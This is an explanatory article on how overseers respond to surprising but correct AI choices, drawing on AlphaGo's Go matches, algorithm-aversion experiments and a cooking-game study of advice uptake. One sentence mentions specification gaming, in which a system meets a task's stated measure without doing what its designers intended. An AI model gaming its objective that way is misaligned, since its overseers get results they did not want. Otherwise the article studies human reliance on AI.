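# How people respond to surprising but correct AI decisions, and what this does to human oversight

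## What is a surprising but correct AI choice?

A surprising but correct AI choice is one that the system's overseer did not expect and would not have made, but that was the best available given what anyone could know at the time. An overseer here is a person who can accept, correct or overrule what the system does, or whose ratings train it. The overseer is surprised immediately, but it may take hours or years to establish that the choice was correct, and until then a bad mistake can look the same. How people react to such choices affects how much they gain from a system that judges better than they do, and how well they catch its mistakes.

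The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game (counting both players' moves), which has since become shorthand for machine creativity.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. At move 37 AlphaGo, playing black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally against one of Lee's stones. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they normally play it closer to the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank (9-dan) who was commentating in English, took the move for a transmission error, according to a viewer's account in *Stonefight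 at the Goke Corral*. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, a commentator double-checks his screens for a mistake while saying, "I think we're seeing an original move". Lee took 15 minutes to answer it, as Bailey recounts in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*

Opinion changed within the day. On the date of the game, Kierulf called the shoulder hit creative in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), noting that it made two earlier stones in the same area work together and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. At the press conference, Redmond said that AlphaGo had played some dangerous-looking moves and managed to make them work (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, 2016).

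By then, AlphaGo had won. During the game, the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while the program's estimate of its own chances climbed through the second half. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said afterwards that the commentators' doubts had left his own team unsure towards the end. People were therefore probably persuaded in large part by the result. KataGo, a newer Go program, later provided a better check. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis makes one other exchange of moves first and then plays exactly the same shoulder hit. The move is still somewhat overrated, since modern programs rate a few alternatives about as highly and their estimate of who is winning hardly changes when it is played. But Move 37 is a sound example of a surprising but correct choice because it was a very good move that nobody expected.

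Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, attributes to AlphaGo's own calculations. The figure is often misreported. It estimates how likely a human player was to choose the move, not its chance of winning. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains that one neural network selected moves and another predicted the winner, and that the developers first trained the system on thousands of expert games so that it could learn how humans play. (The same page shortens the figure to a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being used", which invites the misreading.) AlphaGo played the move even though it estimated that almost no human would. Google gives the same odds for the move with which Lee won the fourth game, so either player can make a rare move, and rarity alone doesn't show whether a move is good.

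### The same program's mistakes

AlphaGo lost game 4 to Lee three days after move 37. Lee's move 78 was a wedge into the centre of the board, and AlphaGo answered it badly at move 79. In posts quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo estimated its winning chances at around 70% at move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87. The program was therefore in trouble for eight moves before its estimate reflected it. It then played several more strange moves that lost further points, and resigned.

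Commentators had wondered all week whether AlphaGo's odd moves were errors. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* notes that they had usually turned out to be merely unusual. Move 79, however, was an error, and anyone who had learned from the first three games to give the program the benefit of the doubt would have mistakenly done so here too.

It was less clear whether AlphaGo chose well in Game 5. Early on, in a fight in the bottom right corner, it played a series of moves that left a group of its own stones dead. Hassabis wrote that day of an "initial big mistake", in a post that Fortune (2016) reproduced. Google's running log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), said the move looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. Redmond thought it had lost AlphaGo about five points but was not fatal,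 and AlphaGo went on to win.

Six months later, Fan Hui and two 9-dan professionals published *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), a commentary that drew on AlphaGo's internal data. They report that AlphaGo's win estimate barely moved when the stones died, and conclude that the program was not confused as it had been in game 4. The steady estimate is limited evidence for this, because in game 4 the estimate had also stayed high straight after the blunder. Better evidence is that the estimate in game 5 then rose, passing 70% by move 68 and reaching 84% by move 90, as AlphaGo used the stones it had given up to profit elsewhere on the board. Even with the full records and half a year to study them, the experts reached no clear verdict. They also call the choice foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move, and suggest that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish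 the game early.

The commentators' reaction was reasonable. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, remarked in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that a lot of Go software plays many sensible moves and then "suddenly loses the plot". For a professional brought up on such programs, "error" was a sensible first guess about a very odd move. That guess was wrong about move 37 and right about move 79, but no one could have told which move was the mistake from how they looked.

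### Two senses of "correct"

People may call a decision correct because it was the best choice given the information available at the time, or because it turned out well. Usually both are true, but not always. Suppose someone offers you an even-money bet of $10 that a fair die will not land on six. You would win five times out of six, for an average gain of about $6.67, so you should take it. If the die then lands on six, you lose $10, and your decision was correct in the first sense but not the second. The person who bet on six made a poor decision that turned out well.

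"Correct" is used from here on in the first sense, unless the text says otherwise, because an overseer has to decide before the outcome is known and can judge only whether the choice is sound.

Lee's move 78 in game 4 against AlphaGo won him the game, and spectators called it brilliant. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond had gone through the variations and was convinced that the move did not work. Amateur players in a forum discussion, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (Solomon and Kirby), similarly concluded that a different reply at move 79 would have left Lee worse off. Yet Solomon also argued that move 78 was the best Lee had, because it was the most complicated option and the most likely to draw a mistake. If that is right, the move was a sound choice even though a perfect opponent would have refuted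 it.

A choice is also correct only relative to an aim. DeepMind built AlphaGo to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Human players tend to judge their position by the size of their lead, so they saw some of AlphaGo's safest moves as slack. In Go this confusion is easy to clear up, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the result is known within hours. Elsewhere, a surprising choice may be a very effective way to pursue an aim that nobody wanted. One example is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a task's stated measure without doing what its designers intended.

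### Four cases

An AI choice can be expected or surprising to its overseer, and it can be correct or wrong. What the overseer should do depends on both.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Accept it, and spend little time on it. | Overrule it. But the overseer would have made the same mistake, so only an outside check, such as a random audit or a second opinion, is likely to reveal it. |
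| **Surprising** | Accept it, and try to learn from it. Overruling it throws away the system's advantage. | Overrule it. This is the case that most people have in mind when they think of human oversight. |

An overseer can tell whether a choice is surprising, but not whether it is correct. The overseer should accept a surprising choice if it is correct and block it if it is wrong. When delay does little harm, it is sensible to hold the choice back while asking for reasons, trying it on a small scale or getting someone else to look.

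When the decision cannot wait, whether to accept a surprising choice depends on how likely it is to be correct and how much is at stake. Let *p* be the overseer's probability that the choice is correct, *G* the gain from accepting it if it is, and *L* the loss from accepting it if it is not, both measured against what the overseer would have done instead. Accepting is the better bet when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% when *L* equals *G* but 90% when *L* is nine times *G*, so an overseer may reasonably block a choice that is probably correct.

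Surprise also depends on who is watching and when. In their commentary *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan, Gu and Zhou had to assure readers that a strange early move in one of the program's games against itself was not a misprint. By April 2017 Zhou, a former world champion, felt that "no move is impossible to play anymore" (DeepMind, 2017). A professional who has trained with modern programs would find move 37 much less startling than Redmond did.

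### What changes when the system is better than the overseer

A system that closely copies people will rarely surprise them, but it also cannot do much better than they do. To do better than its overseer, a system has to make correct choices that the overseer would not have made.

Imagine 100 yes-or-no decisions. The overseer alone would get 70 right, and the system gets 90 right. The system's lead of 20 can only come from decisions where it is right and the overseer would have been wrong, so at least 20 of its choices must be surprising and correct. In practice there will be more, because the system will also get some decisions wrong that the overseer would have got right. Say there are 5 of those. Then there must be 25 of the other kind, and the overseer faces 30 surprises, of which 25 are correct and 5 are wrong. (On 5 further decisions both are wrong, and nothing looks odd.)

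An overseer who overrules all 30 surprises gets 70 answers right, the same as without the system. Accepting all 30 gives 90, and sorting them perfectly would give 95. As the system improves, the minimum number of surprising but correct choices rises with its lead over the overseer. The total number of surprises need not rise, since a bad system can also produce many, but the overseer ought to accept a growing share of them.

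They also get harder to judge. All 30 of those choices look wrong to the overseer, who is mistaken about 25 of them, so the overseer's own opinion can't separate the correct choices from the errors. The overseer needs other evidence, such as an explanation or a test, and following an explanation may itself take skill that the overseer lacks. Even an expert may be unable to spot the remaining errors. In the forum discussion of move 79, one participant reported that An Younggil, a professional who had been watching the game, did not see the stronger reply either.

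### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, but here trust means believing that a system will do well, and reliance means acting on its output. Lee described a change in trust when he said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a calculating machine until he saw it play creatively. As its opponent, he did not rely on it. People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. A tired clerk, for example, may accept a program's suggestions because checking them takes too long. A doctor may trust a diagnostic system but still follow a hospital rule requiring her to use her own judgement. In experiments, asking people how much they trust a system therefore measures something different from observing what they do with its advice.

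Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI output, and over-reliance is accepting incorrect AI output. In the example of the 100 decisions, the overseer who overrules every surprise under-relies 25 times. The one who accepts everything over-relies 10 times, including the 5 mistakes that both overseers make. Algorithm aversion, a general preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, leads to under-reliance.

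Where the output is a number, people can also go part of the way towards it, and researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an estate agent thinks a house will sell for $300,000. An algorithm then predicts $400,000, and she revises her figure to $330,000. She has moved $30,000 of a possible $100,000, so her weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the algorithm and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

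The measure captures how much she relied on the advice, not whether she was right to. If the house sells for $395,000, she would have done better to move much further, and if it sells for $310,000, she moved too far. But she would need the algorithm's record over many houses, not just one sale, to judge how much weight it deserves.

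## Do people abandon algorithms after seeing them err?

Watching an algorithm make many forecasts can lead people to make worse decisions about how far to rely on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) reported five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a less accurate human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Later studies have narrowed this finding by showing that people who have not yet seen an algorithm err often prefer its advice to a person's.

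### The forecasting experiments

In three of the five experiments, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read a real past applicant's file, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and estimated as a percentile how successful that person had been compared with classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had used the records of hundreds of past students to build a model to make the same forecasts from the same information.

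The researchers randomly divided the first experiment's 361 participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, each followed by the true result. Another group made its own 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A third group did both, and the control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made ten more forecasts, with $1 for each one that fell within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

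*An example data analysis*, a later re-analysis of the data, gives the number of people who chose the model in each group. *Reproducing the original findings* gives the same counts for a larger experiment, in which 1,036 online participants estimated how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The practice stage had ten forecasts, and participants then bet on a single forecast.

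| What participants had seen | Chose the model (business students) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts only | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model perform cut its share of the bets by about 40 percentage points in the first task and 14 in the second. People were no less willing to bet on themselves after seeing their own forecasts miss.

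Yet the model was better at both tasks. Its forecasts of students' success were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts, and its forecasts of airline traffic were off by 4.3 ranks, compared with 8.3. In the student task, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

Pride in their own judgement can't fully explain why people avoided the model. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, and those who had seen the model perform still tended to avoid it. But they were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than people in the first experiment were to choose it over themselves, so pride probably played some part.

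### A sound rule that still missed

Fewer than two in ten of the model's forecasts were accurate enough to earn the dollar. Much of the error was unavoidable, because no formula can predict exactly from an application how a student will do years later. Participants who abandoned the model over such errors gave up a sound rule for a forecaster whose errors were larger.

How unreasonable this was depends on what people had seen. The control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so only about 18% of the time. People who watched only the model therefore learned that it was much less accurate than they had probably expected, and they had no comparable evidence about themselves. They failed to consider that the task would be just as hard for them.

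People who saw both forecasters could compare them, but 15 forecasts is a small sample. In the first experiment, only 61 of the 90 people in this group saw the model do better, so about a third had some grounds for choosing their own forecasts. The airline experiment is stronger evidence of a mistake, because 230 of 255 people saw the model do better, and its average error was about half of theirs. The share choosing the model should have been well above the control group's 54%, but it was only 42% of this group. Even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it, and in the same direction in the fourth.

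Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of the four experiments. The researchers did not match the errors one by one, so the mistakes compared were not strictly the same. But the human errors were larger on average, which should have made confidence in the human fall further.

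Some of their other measures are less lopsided. Before seeing any forecasts, people in the airline experiment expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. With experience of the forecaster in question, people roughly halved both estimates, to about 15 and 8. The true figures were 6 and 2. They had evidently learned from their own errors and still thought the model more likely to be exactly right, but many bet on themselves anyway. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human one. It seems that people had to think the model was clearly better before they would give up the human forecast.

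### Why errors cost an algorithm more

One proposed cause is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. The control group's guess of 30 states out of 50 fits this. A stronger version is that people accept that algorithms will err but believe a human might get everything right. The 2015 results count against the stronger version, because every group that rated both forecasters thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In the airline experiment, seeing the model err reduced its share of the bets from 63% to 55% even among people who believed it was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

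High expectations can also lead people to judge an algorithm by the wrong standard. Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst now works, describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They then kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They judged the algorithm against their goal rather than against the human forecasts they used instead.

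Another possible cause is a belief that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. If a person will improve and a machine won't, an error is a better guide to the machine's future performance than to the person's. Participants in the 2015 paper rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. But their own forecasts barely improved in the experiment where all 206 participants saw both forecasters. They missed by 29.1 percentiles on average during the practice stage and by 28.6 afterwards, while the model missed by 22.6 both times.

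Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies. They found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. When the researchers showed that an algorithm had learned from past errors, people trusted it more and chose it more often, according to a summary in The Living Library. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found in five experiments with 1,167 participants that people used an algorithm more in financial and healthcare tasks when it was simply labeled "learning".

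Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, found something similar after a run of errors. Their 300 participants classified shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. The return to accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. When the system announced that its model had been updated, trust rose above its starting level. An apology worked less well, and a denial of fault worked least well. The AI's accuracy was the same whichever message people saw, so believing that a machine has changed strongly affects trust. This effect is useful if the machine has changed, but it is dangerous when people wrongly believe it has.

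In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a third explanation. From nine studies with 4,820 participants, they concluded that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. Going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 2 feels worse than going from an error of 10 to 12. This makes a forecaster whose errors vary widely attractive.

Suppose that how bad an error feels equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then feels as if it is off by 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but those errors feel like only about 1.6 on average. Someone who judges by how the errors feel will therefore prefer the person.

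Uncertainty strengthens the effect. Under the same square-root rule, the gap between errors of 1 and 5 feels like 1.2, while the gap between errors of 16 and 20 feels like less than 0.5. As a domain gets less predictable, the algorithm's advantage matters less to people and its chance of a perfect forecast shrinks. According to Chicago Booth's account of the experiments, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty rose, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy and even when they recognised that it was better on average. They cared more about the chance of a perfect forecast, which they thought their own predictions offered. Dietvorst's *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (2025) extends the argument to predictions in general, proposing that people care more about being right than about keeping their expected error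 small.

Preferring long shots can be sensible, for instance when only an exact answer is worth anything. But that preference doesn't justify the choices in the 2015 experiments, where the model's forecasts earned more even under a rule that paid only for near hits. It doesn't fully explain those choices either, since participants thought the model was more likely to be perfect. Several of these causes probably contributed. All three concern errors that people could see, and none requires the algorithm's forecast to have looked odd beforehand.

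### Letting people adjust the forecasts

People may reject algorithms partly because they have to accept forecasts they suspect are wrong, so letting them adjust the forecasts might help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants that a model for predicting pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

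People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average.

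Their final forecasts improved, mainly because more of them used the model. The adjustments themselves did not help much. In one experiment, people randomly assigned to change the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than people assigned to use them unchanged. Allowing changes of any size was also risky when the number of changes was limited. When participants in the airline task could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, many more chose the model, but on average they did no better than people who had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use the model at all.

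Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also made people more tolerant of errors. In the experiment with random assignment, participants learned how far off their first ten forecasts had been and then chose a method for ten more. Only those who had been unable to adjust the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied with their method. Later, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to.

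Letting people make small adjustments works well for getting them to use a better forecaster, but it is weak oversight, because someone who can move a forecast by only two percentiles can't correct a serious mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts reduced error and their small ones were unnecessary. A tight limit would block the useful adjustments and allow only the unnecessary ones. Such a limit makes sense when the overseer knows nothing beyond what the model has, as in these experiments, but not when the overseer may have important extra information.

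### When people prefer the algorithm

Most people in the control groups in the table above, who had seen no forecasts, bet on the model. The 2015 paper therefore did not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though many writers have cited it as evidence that they do.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, examined this starting point. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those estimates. The weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the distance people moved from their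 first estimate toward the advice, averaged 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to earlier participants.

People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice on less mechanical questions. When they forecast the chart positions of pop songs, the weight of advice was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. When they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, it was 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people. The team also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

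Participants in another experiment did the airline task from the 2015 paper without seeing any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself, which would make people reluctant to take anyone's advice.

The two sets of findings mostly fit together. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm err, and they preferred it, as did most people in the 2015 control groups. Her experiments rule out a general dislike of algorithms, but they don't contradict the 2015 result because they don't test what happens after people see mistakes. The measures also differ, since a person can move a third of the way towards a piece of advice without being willing to rely on it entirely, as the 2015 participants had to.

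Logg and colleagues mention one result that fits less well. In an earlier study, people still favoured the advice of a computer "expert system" after seeing it make errors, so seeing errors evidently does not always end a preference for the machine.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment by Logg's team, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weight of advice is about 0.5 for a single person, who is as likely to be right as the participant, and close to 1 for an average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, so they fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

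### How general is the aversion?

Dietvorst's team ran the airline experiment with 1,036 participants to repeat a smaller one with 410, because similar studies before the smaller one had given weaker results. The larger experiment confirmed that seeing an algorithm err drives people away from it, though the effect was much smaller than in the student task.

Later research has found harsher judgement of machines in some settings but not in others. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, examined in 1,199 people how far the harsher judgement of an algorithm's mistakes depends on whether using an algorithm is the conventional way to do the job. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an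 algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Like Logg's experiments, this experiment tested how people respond to a source's label, so it doesn't show how they would react to a known mistake.

Two large reviews suggest that the setting matters a great deal. One, Qin and colleagues' *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. Jackson Lu, a co-author of the paper, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans and that the task does not call for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human.

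The other review, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 consumers. It found a mild aversion to AI on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the field and with what researchers called the AI, and the review describes it as fast-changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular case.

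Both reviews cover general preferences between AI and people rather than reactions to watching a system fail. Still, Lu's first condition plausibly connects to the 2015 experiments. Participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Those who had seen it were about equally confident in the two, so they no longer saw the model as more capable, and most of them chose the human.

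### When the error comes, and what kind it is

How much a mistake damages trust may also depend on when it happens. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a simulated AI sorting 14 images. Some participants acted as military operators looking for security risks, others as social media moderators protecting children. Most participants saw the AI make exactly one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, and the rest saw none. The mistake was either minor or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point.

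Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant who had seen the first image misclassified wrote that the later correct answers had changed their opinion of the tool from bad to "surprisingly really good".

In the military setting, a severe final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect there, because its 16 conditions averaged only about 23 people each. The overall difference between the settings was also not significant, so these results don't show that late errors matter only when the stakes are high. When the researchers left out the people who had seen no errors, the evidence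 that timing and severity reinforce each other weakened (p = 0.08).

The timing result could also be explained by when participants gave their ratings, which was straight after the last image. A final error was still fresh then, and no correct decisions had followed it. Someone who works with a system every day has no obvious "last" image. Freel and colleagues note that earlier experiments with robots also had conflicting results on timing. Late failures hurt trust most in one, while severe errors at the start did in another. Their own experiment shows that one error in 14 can leave quite different levels of trust depending on where it falls and what it is, even though the system's accuracy is the same. The experiment measured only stated trust, so it is unknown whether people would also have relied on the system less.

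Seeing an AI make errors on easy tasks can also make people rely on it less on hard ones. Pareek and colleagues showed participants images of familiar things, such as a rectangle or an octopus, and of invented shapes or obscure animals that participants could not identify. Nobody told them whether the AI was right. When it began to get the familiar images wrong, participants also agreed with it less often about the unfamiliar ones, which they could not check. They were using the errors they could see to estimate how many they were missing. That is reasonable if the system is about as accurate on both kinds of task. But if it is poor at tasks people find easy and excellent at tasks they can't do, its visible mistakes will lead them to reject its advice where they need it most.

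## Do people reject correct advice because it surprises them?

The people who abandoned the model in Dietvorst's experiments had seen it make mistakes. But an overseer can also reject a choice before anything has gone wrong, because the choice looks like a mistake. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a task with a known best answer that most people think is wrong. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) used a computer game set in a burger kitchen. Most players ignored the best advice at first, and about half still weren't following it by the end. Surprise was a large part of the reason, but some players tried the advice, got worse results and sensibly gave it up.

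### A kitchen without its chef

The player manages three virtual workers and tries to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, then cooking, then plating. Whenever a worker is free, the player can assign them a task or leave them idle. Workers differ in how quickly they do each task, and the player learns how long a worker takes on a task only by assigning it.

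| Steps needed | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players first played two rounds with all three workers. In this setup, the best possible time is 20 steps, and the server should never cook. Then the chef left, and they played four more rounds with only the sous-chef and the server. The researchers told players that the best strategy had changed, and showed some of them the tip "Server should cook twice".

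With the chef gone, cooking delays everything else, so the server and the sous-chef have to share it. This looks like bad management because the server takes 50% longer than the sous-chef to cook a burger. The best plan takes 34 steps. The server chops one burger and then cooks two in a row, while the sous-chef chops the other three, cooks two, and has time to plate two.

The tip is only slightly better than the obvious alternative. Lee and Sinchaisri point out in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that a player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking just once. The plans are probably so close because the sous-chef cooks three burgers in 24 steps, the same time the server takes to cook two. The extra step still reduced a player's bonus, from $0.75 for a round of exactly 34 steps to $0.35 for one of 35 or 36.

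### How the researchers found the tip

Bastani and colleagues first recorded 172 people playing this version of the game without advice about the understaffed kitchen. They also trained a neural network to play it well by trial and error, and used the network to estimate the value of each possible action. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the score a player can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing perfectly from then on. An algorithm then estimated how much each candidate tip would have improved the recorded games:

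gain from a tip = average, over recorded games, of the sum of [*Q*(*s*, action under the tip) − *Q*(*s*, action the player took)]

Each candidate was a short rule that assigned a worker a task a certain number of times. The researchers used games played by the weakest quarter of players, the people they most wanted to help, and discarded rules that seldom applied or often contradicted the network. "Server should cook twice" ranked first, with an expected saving of 2.32 steps.

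The calculation assumes that players who adopt the tip will keep facing much the same situations as before and, because it uses *Q*, that they will play perfectly after each move. These assumptions may not hold for real players. Someone who sends the server to cook also has to rearrange everyone else's work, and may do it badly.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same 172 people to pick from a list the tip that would most help future players. The most popular choices were "Server should cook once" (28%) and "Server should never cook" (24%). Experienced players had evidently seen that the server needed to cook more than before, but not how much more. A third tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", came from a simple count of how people's moves differed from the best ones. It is part of the best plan but doesn't address the cooking.

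### Who followed it

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned new players to one of the three tips or to no tip. According to Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, 1,965 people began this version, and the results cover only the 1,011 who finished it and passed the researchers' checks.

| Tip shown once the chef had left | Average steps in the last round | Finished in 34 steps |
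|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | under 1% |
| Server should cook twice (algorithm) | 37.1 | 19% |
| Server should cook once (earlier players) | 37.6 | under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice (simple count) | 38.4 | under 1% |

The algorithm's tip was the only one that helped a substantial number of players find the best plan. But only 24% to 48% of the players who saw it followed it, depending on the round, compared with 83% to 88% for the earlier players' tip. The share following the algorithm's tip roughly doubled over the four rounds.

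These figures make the earlier players' tip look more persuasive than it was. People who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often as people who had been advised to, so the advice mostly matched what people would have done anyway. The algorithm's tip changed what many more people did, even though most people rejected it at first. How often people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of its influence unless we also know what they would have done without it.

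Nobody told the players where the tips came from, so distrust of algorithms can't explain why so few followed the best one. The likely reason is that they had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server away from the cooking. The tip "Server should cook once" went against that habit a little, and "Server should cook twice" went against it more. When the researchers asked people who had played only with the full staff to imagine losing the chef, even they most often recommended that the server shouldn't cook.

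In a separate version of the experiment, 1,317 people kept all three workers throughout. The same algorithm's tip in this version was "Chef should never plate", which is much less surprising given how slowly the chef plates. People followed this tip and the earlier players' tip at more similar rates than in the other version.

### Why players dropped the tip

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who had seen the tip "Server should cook twice" and compared them with what those players did. Many ignored the tip because it made no sense to them to give more cooking to a slow server. Others couldn't work out how to fit it into their plan. One asked whether chopping counted as cooking, and another lost track of how often the server had cooked.

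Some players tried the tip and did worse, so they had good reason to think it was bad. One followed it in the first round without the chef and took 41 steps, then had the server cook once in each remaining round and took 38 every time. Another took 38 steps with the server cooking once, 40 with the tip, and 36 after going back to cooking once.

They would have needed more attempts to see that the tip was good. One player who followed it throughout took 35 steps, then 40, then 34 twice. If that player had given up after the second round, the tip would have looked unreliable. Following correct advice can make results worse until the person adjusts the rest of their plan to it, and they can't tell from the first poor result whether the advice or the rest of the plan is wrong.

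Players sometimes returned to the tip when their own approach wasn't working. One person found the tip counterintuitive and played the first two rounds without it, taking 38 steps in each. After finishing the last two rounds in 34 steps each, the player wrote, "But then I had trouble, so I tried it and came out ahead".

Lee and Sinchaisri then had 60 new people play the game with the tip and asked them what had kept them from adopting it at any point. The tip felt counterintuitive to 65% of them, 57% said that trying to follow it had led to bad outcomes, and 47% had found it difficult to implement. Another 57% had worried that experimenting would cost them money. (People could agree with more than one reason.)

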